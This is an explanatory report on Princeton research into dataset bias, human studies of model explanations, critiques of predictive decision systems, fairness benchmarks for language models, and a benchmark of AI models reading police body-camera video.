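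They then replaced most of the classifier's ImageNet training pictures with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9 to 87.8 percent, partly because the training and test pictures were collected in the same way. DollarStreet, a separate collection of household photographs from many countries, is a fairer test. Average accuracy there over 13 classes rose from 60 to 69 percent, though it fell for stoves and dustbins.

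Each picture cost $1.08 and the whole collection cost about $67,000, not counting the researchers' time. That is cheap for a test set, but a dataset the size of ImageNet would be very expensive at the same price per picture.

### Explanations made of concepts

The methods for correcting bias depend on someone knowing which correlation to remove. Zeyu Wang's team ended their paper by asking what happens if researchers don't notice the correlation. Explanations of a model's outputs might help, if they are accurate and people can understand them. The lab tested both conditions in its work on interpretability.

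Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied methods that explain a model's prediction using concepts people can name. One explanation of "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, and includes 35 more concepts. Researchers find these weights by running the model on a probe dataset, a second collection of pictures in which people have labeled the concepts.

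The choice of probe dataset greatly affected the explanations. The team explained the same scene-recognition model with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Another method labels individual units inside the network, and 60 of the 123 units the team examined got very different labels with the two datasets. One was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The datasets contain different things (dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's), so the team advises using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

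They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale adjusted for how common each label is, the median score was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scenes. All five main concepts for "bathroom," including toilet and shower, were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a model recognizes bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably isn't recognizing bathrooms by their toilets. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the scene model had a far larger training set than the concept models. But the results still cast doubt on the explanations' assumption that the model has learned the concepts.

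In the third part, 125 online workers each looked at ten pictures. Those given concept-based explanations marked which concepts were present, and the system used their answers to determine which of four scenes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) | Model's prediction identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
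| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures, no concepts | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. They base this limit on a separate question about which explanation people would prefer, given that longer ones matched the model more often. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. The limit therefore reflects stated preferences, and nobody was tested on the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. The more informative result is that even eight concepts were barely more useful than a few example pictures.

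Ruth Fong, a Princeton colleague, co-wrote this study and both of the Kim-led studies described below. She had worked on explaining neural networks since her doctorate at Oxford, where she and Andrea Vedaldi developed Net2Vec. Net2Vec uses 1,197 concepts and is one of the methods criticized in the study for using too many.

### HIVE: can people spot a wrong prediction?

The concept study adapted its design from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people. Researchers had often defended their explanation methods with a few hand-picked examples. Kim's team compared four methods on the same tasks in 19 studies, each with 50 online workers.

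GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps showing which parts of a picture contributed to a prediction. ProtoPNet matches parts of the picture to prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. Most of the pictures were of birds, and the team hid the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. These are the results for birds:

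| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right choice of four when the model was correct (%) | Right choice of four when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | Not tested |

The explanations did little to help people spot errors. With GradCAM, participants believed two thirds of the wrong predictions, and when the model was wrong, their choices among the four options were about as accurate as guesses. Kim and colleagues attribute the misplaced belief to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept whatever seems to support a given answer. The studies can't show that the explanations caused this belief, because no group judged predictions without them. The team left that group out because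 the species names were hidden, so its members would have had nothing to base their judgments on.

Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how HIVE tested the prototype methods. It argues that people's detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the models' numerical scores and showed prototypes class by class, which isn't how many of these models classify a picture. The objection is reasonable, particularly for the ProtoPNet results, since that model classifies by adding up weighted scores. But Kim's team had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full tree overwhelming,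 and explanations that need so much simplifying are already of limited use to ordinary people. The objection also doesn't apply to the heatmap results.

### What the users of a bird app wanted

HIVE's participants had no stake in the answers, and most were not bird experts. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users' knowledge of birds and of AI ranged from almost none to professional. Each interview lasted about an hour.

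Most participants were curious about how the app worked, but few would have made an effort to find out. One preferred not to know: "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique." All of them wanted information they could act on. Eight asked to see how confident the app was. Fourteen hoped that explanations would teach them to identify birds themselves, and some wanted to know how to take photographs the app could read more easily.

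The researchers then showed them one correct identification and two wrong ones, with four kinds of explanation for each. Many complained that the heatmaps only highlighted the whole bird. Example photographs were easy to understand but didn't show which features had mattered. People liked lists of concepts better, though some found the numbers off-putting. Fourteen of the 20 named prototypes as a favorite, because birdwatchers also identify birds by matching a wing or a head to a known bird.

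That preference is hard to reconcile with HIVE, where people's judgments of similarity had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The difference may be that Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up the explanations themselves. The interviews show what kind of explanation people would like, but a real model may not produce matches that make as much sense. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone catch a mistake. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would make a learner more likely to believe it.

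### Funding

The National Science Foundation supported all six of the lab's papers discussed here, and Princeton awards and fellowships contributed too. Google Cloud also supported Zeyu Wang's comparison. Meta AI supported GeoDE and employed two of its authors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, helped fund the three studies of explanations.

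## Princeton collaborators and the questions former students took further

Angelina Wang did some of her best-known work outside the lab, with Arvind Narayanan at the Center for Information Technology Policy, part of Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. Some of the center's members contributed to a 2025 British government report on the risks of advanced AI (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

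Princeton set up the Princeton AI Lab in the fall of 2024 to support AI research across the sciences, engineering, social sciences and humanities. Unlike Russakovsky's lab, it is not a research group. Russakovsky was named associate director under Tom Griffiths, who works in both psychology and computer science (Liu, 2024, *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*). According to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), the AI Lab has since become "Princeton AI," one half of a new unit called Data and Intelligent Systems, which Griffiths runs with Arthur Spirling, a professor of politics. The unit planned two new initiatives for the fall of 2026, one on AI alignment and safety under the computer scientist Elad Hazan, and one on AI and society under the sociologist Janet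 Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones. Russakovsky's own page still gave her old title in September 2026, so it isn't clear what post she holds in the new structure.

Wang's curriculum vitae shows where these people worked together. Narayanan and Vertesi sat on her thesis committee. Narayanan co-wrote REVISE with her and Russakovsky, and Wang worked with him and the sociologist Brandon Stewart on a study of manipulative tactics in 100,000 political emails from the 2020 American elections. She and Griffiths studied implicit bias in language models. All of this began before the AI Lab opened, so it came from ties between individuals rather than from the new institute.

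### Against Predictive Optimization

Russakovsky was not an author on Wang's main project with Narayanan. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome when someone makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction.

A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions meets all three criteria. A college that applies a fixed cutoff for test scores doesn't, because it uses no machine learning. A college that trains a model to imitate its past admissions officers doesn't either, because the model copies old judgments instead of forecasting anything. Software that selects neighborhoods for police to patrol is also excluded, because it makes no decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues think these other systems can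 also be harmful, but that they raise different problems.

They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and picked eight that were widespread, had serious consequences and had enough documentation to study.

| System | What it is meant to predict | What it predicts in practice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
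| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whom to interview or hire |
| Navigate | Dropping out of school | Varies, for example enrollment the next fall | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loans and their rates |
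| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone judged the person to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Who joins a program for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policies and their rates |

The gap between the two middle columns is one of the paper's seven objections. ImpactPro is meant to find people who need care, but it predicts what they will cost. A very sick person with poor access to doctors may cost little, so a model can predict costs accurately and still miss people who need care.

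Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. The decision can also affect the outcome. There is evidence that setting higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend makes reoffending more likely.

The predictions are often less accurate than developers suggest. Epic, a healthcare technology company, advertised a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study of the tool in use found a score of 0.63. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant but did about as well as a simple formula that used two. Tools also become less accurate when they are used in new places. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, from 1.5 million cases, but violent reoffending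 was less than a tenth as common in some places that used it. The tool therefore overstated the danger there, and courts detained too many people.

The objection about fairness rests on a mathematical result. Suppose a tool marks people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk, and in both groups 60 percent of those marked high risk and 20 percent of those marked low risk go on to reoffend. If 40 people in the first group reoffend, the tool must have marked 50 as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 don't. If 30 people in the second group reoffend, it must have marked 25 as high risk, of whom 15 reoffend and 10 don't. The risk labels mean the same thing in both groups, but the tool wrongly marked 20 of the 60 people in the first group who never reoffended, or 33 percent, and only 10 of 70 in the second, or 14 percent. Better programming can't remove this difference while the labels keep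 the same meaning and the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the predictions are perfect.

The other two objections concern how people respond to a decision. Wang and colleagues cite a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and left them no way to challenge it. A proper appeals process would need staff, which would reduce the savings that make automation attractive. People may also try to game a system. One proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favored patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, giving them a reason to neglect their health, though few people seem likely to act on it.

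Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs aren't harmful. They found at least some evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but part of it is circumstantial, often because companies disclose so little. They also chose the cases for their importance, so the eight can't show how common the faults are. They extend the argument to the whole category on the grounds that all such systems involve choosing a target, collecting data and acting on a prediction.

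Kleinberg and colleagues had defended prediction by arguing that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying it won't change the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no case this simple among the real systems they studied. Johnson and Zhang had argued that bureaucratic rules, the usual alternative to prediction, tend to be crude, with vague goals that nobody tests. Wang and colleagues reply that governments could test their rules, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can match machine learning.

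Several of the paper's objections to predictive tools also apply to human judges. A judge who sets bail also guesses what a defendant will do, learns about arrests but not undetected crimes, and may be just as hard to challenge. The paper itself describes human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. The objections are good reasons to demand evidence before using a tool, but they give less reason to presume that the older method is better. Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly that a focus on prediction makes officials overlook other options. For example, text messages that remind defendants of their court dates can reduce missed appearances without anyone having to predict who will miss one. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a later working paper, develops this argument and calls for judging predictive systems by the effects of introducing them, not just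 by their accuracy.

### Several fairness tests instead of one score

In her last year at Princeton, Wang also worked with Russakovsky and Aaron Hertzmann of Adobe Research on how to report fairness. AI researchers often rank models on a leaderboard by a single score. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) proposes keeping the benchmarks but dropping the rankings. Its benchmark suites are collections of tests whose results stay separate.

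Their first example is a language model that helps choose scholarship winners. One model might ignore race and another might take it into account. Which is preferable depends on the scholarship's purpose and what the law allows, and a single fairness score would hide the difference between the models.

The second example is a program that writes captions for images. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene. Transgender and non-binary people may object to having a machine guess theirs. Suppose one test gives points for stating gender correctly and another for leaving it out. A model that always states it correctly scores 100 and 0, and a model that never mentions it scores 0 and 100. A leaderboard that averages the two scores would rank the models equally at 50, although each group would clearly prefer one of them.

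This complicates Wang and Russakovsky's 2021 suggestion that captions just use "person." They later proposed asking the people in a picture how they identify and using that in the caption. That could work for photographs people share with friends, but hardly for millions of pictures from the web.

Wang and colleagues also warn about training models to do well on fairness tests. A test for vulgar language may help find problems, but a model tuned to pass it may delete harmless uses of slurs that a group has reclaimed. And a developer can equalize error rates by making the model worse for most groups.

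The article contains no experiments, and it leaves users with a practical problem because they still have to pick a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts and affected people discuss the results, and they accept a ranking for a particular use if its makers state which values they put first. This takes time and money that many users won't have. Reporting results separately also makes it easier for a company to advertise the tests on which its model does well.

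### When treating groups alike is a mistake

Wang took the scholarship example further after she left for Stanford. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group membership.

But ignoring differences between groups can produce factual errors. American law allows men to be drafted but not women. An employer may ban baseball caps but must usually accommodate a hijab. When the researchers asked Claude about military fitness requirements, it answered that they were the same for men and women.

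The team wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four test facts, such as which social group was overrepresented in an occupation or which religious group faced persecution in a country, and four test values, such as which of two insults does more harm. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Two scores summarize the results:

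DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

- A, B and C count the answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups differ. A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C "no difference."
- D and E count the times the model picks one group or the other in the 1,000 questions where it should pick neither.

DiffAware measures how often a model recognizes a real difference between groups. CtxtAware measures how well it limits such distinctions to the questions that call for them. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

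The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked the fairest on two popular older benchmarks, scoring 0.95 or higher, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general abilities had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The team tested four prompts from earlier research telling models to be fair, such as an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might now deny it. The exception was the benchmark on asylum claims, where the prompts may have made models more willing to grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

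These results are strongest for the factual questions, because the others build in a view that users may not share. One benchmark marks it correct to say that more effort should be made to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, an answer that an opponent of affirmative action would mark wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their own values and not to average them. All the questions are also multiple choice, a format that Wang had criticized a year earlier because it may not predict what a model writes freely. All ten models are now old, so the scores don't describe today's systems.

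Dora Zhao, another former student, asked a similar question about datasets. *Position* (2024), a paper she co-wrote, examines 135 image and text datasets and finds that their creators often use words such as "diversity" without saying exactly what they mean. It applies measurement theory from the social sciences. Under this approach, a creator defines the kind of diversity the dataset should have, chooses something to count, and then checks that the count captures the definition.

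Whether a dataset counts as diverse depends on the definition of diversity. GeoDE, a collection of photographs the lab paid for, is diverse in where its pictures come from, but it can't be diverse in the people it shows, because none are identifiable. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) starts from the five meanings of diversity that Zhao and her co-authors distinguished, which include the content of the data, the demographics of the people in it, and the background of the annotators. The paper tests measures of content and demographic diversity.

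### Reading police video

Russakovsky's own recent work includes a benchmark built with social scientists. For *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected public video from American police body cameras. Stewart, who had worked with Wang and Narayanan on the political emails, was a senior author, and the team also included University of Pennsylvania researchers.

Video from a body-worn camera is hard for a model to interpret. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the camera moves with the wearer, hands block the view, and long stretches of routine separate important events. Police footage is also often dark and blurred.

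The dataset has 185 hours of video from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labeled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The team then tested 12 models. On one-minute clips, the best were right about 77 percent of the time and the worst 11 percent. Even strong models had trouble recognizing a drawn weapon.

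The models named, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do considerably better. The team found that several general-purpose models were unreliable at this task, but it didn't test the specialized products that police departments already buy, so the results don't show how well those products work.

Chung, a doctoral student in the lab, told Princeton Engineering that even 95 percent accuracy would be too low. Serious events are rare, which helps explain why. Suppose 50 of 10,000 one-minute clips show a drawn weapon, and a model correctly classifies 95 percent of the clips with weapons and 95 percent of those without. It will flag about 48 of the 50 clips with weapons and miss the other two or three. It will also flag roughly 500 clips that show no weapon, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

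Such a model could still be useful for sorting, since a person would watch about 545 clips instead of 10,000. Russakovsky believes AI can cut reviewing time a hundredfold or more, but the reduction in this example is only about eighteenfold. A hundredfold reduction would require the model to raise false alarms on no more than about one in 200 ordinary clips.

### Public views on AI risk

Russakovsky wants a person to stay involved whenever software reviews police video, and she wants the system to combine the footage with other records, such as police reports. Her co-author Gonzalez Saez-Diez said a model might detect a fight or a gun, but that deciding who was to blame was a human problem.

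Russakovsky is more broadly concerned about technology that works badly for some groups. "We have a long history of building technology that leaves populations behind," she told Schwarz in an interview for *More checks make AI fairer* (2024). Her examples were seat belts that nobody had tested on women and a kidney test that made it harder for African Americans to get treatment. She expects AI to repeat this history unless developers consider how their tools affect different people. On her page, she recommends two books on the causes of bias in technology, by Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Umoja Noble. She does not discuss catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI, on that page or in her comments to Schwarz and Princeton Engineering.

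Narayanan took a public position on how quickly AI will change society in "AI as Normal Technology," an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on predictive optimization. The essay compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In a comment to the federal government, Princeton researchers cite the essay and make a similar argument (Princeton CITP, 2025). They write that "diffusion proceeds glacially" despite rapid advances in methods, and give the example of the dynamo, which took four decades to make factories more productive, since their owners had to redesign them completely first. They therefore want the government to invest in the infrastructure and institutions that help people use AI well. Because the comment was written on behalf of a group and dates from May 2025, it is only a rough guide to Narayanan's own views at the end of 2026.
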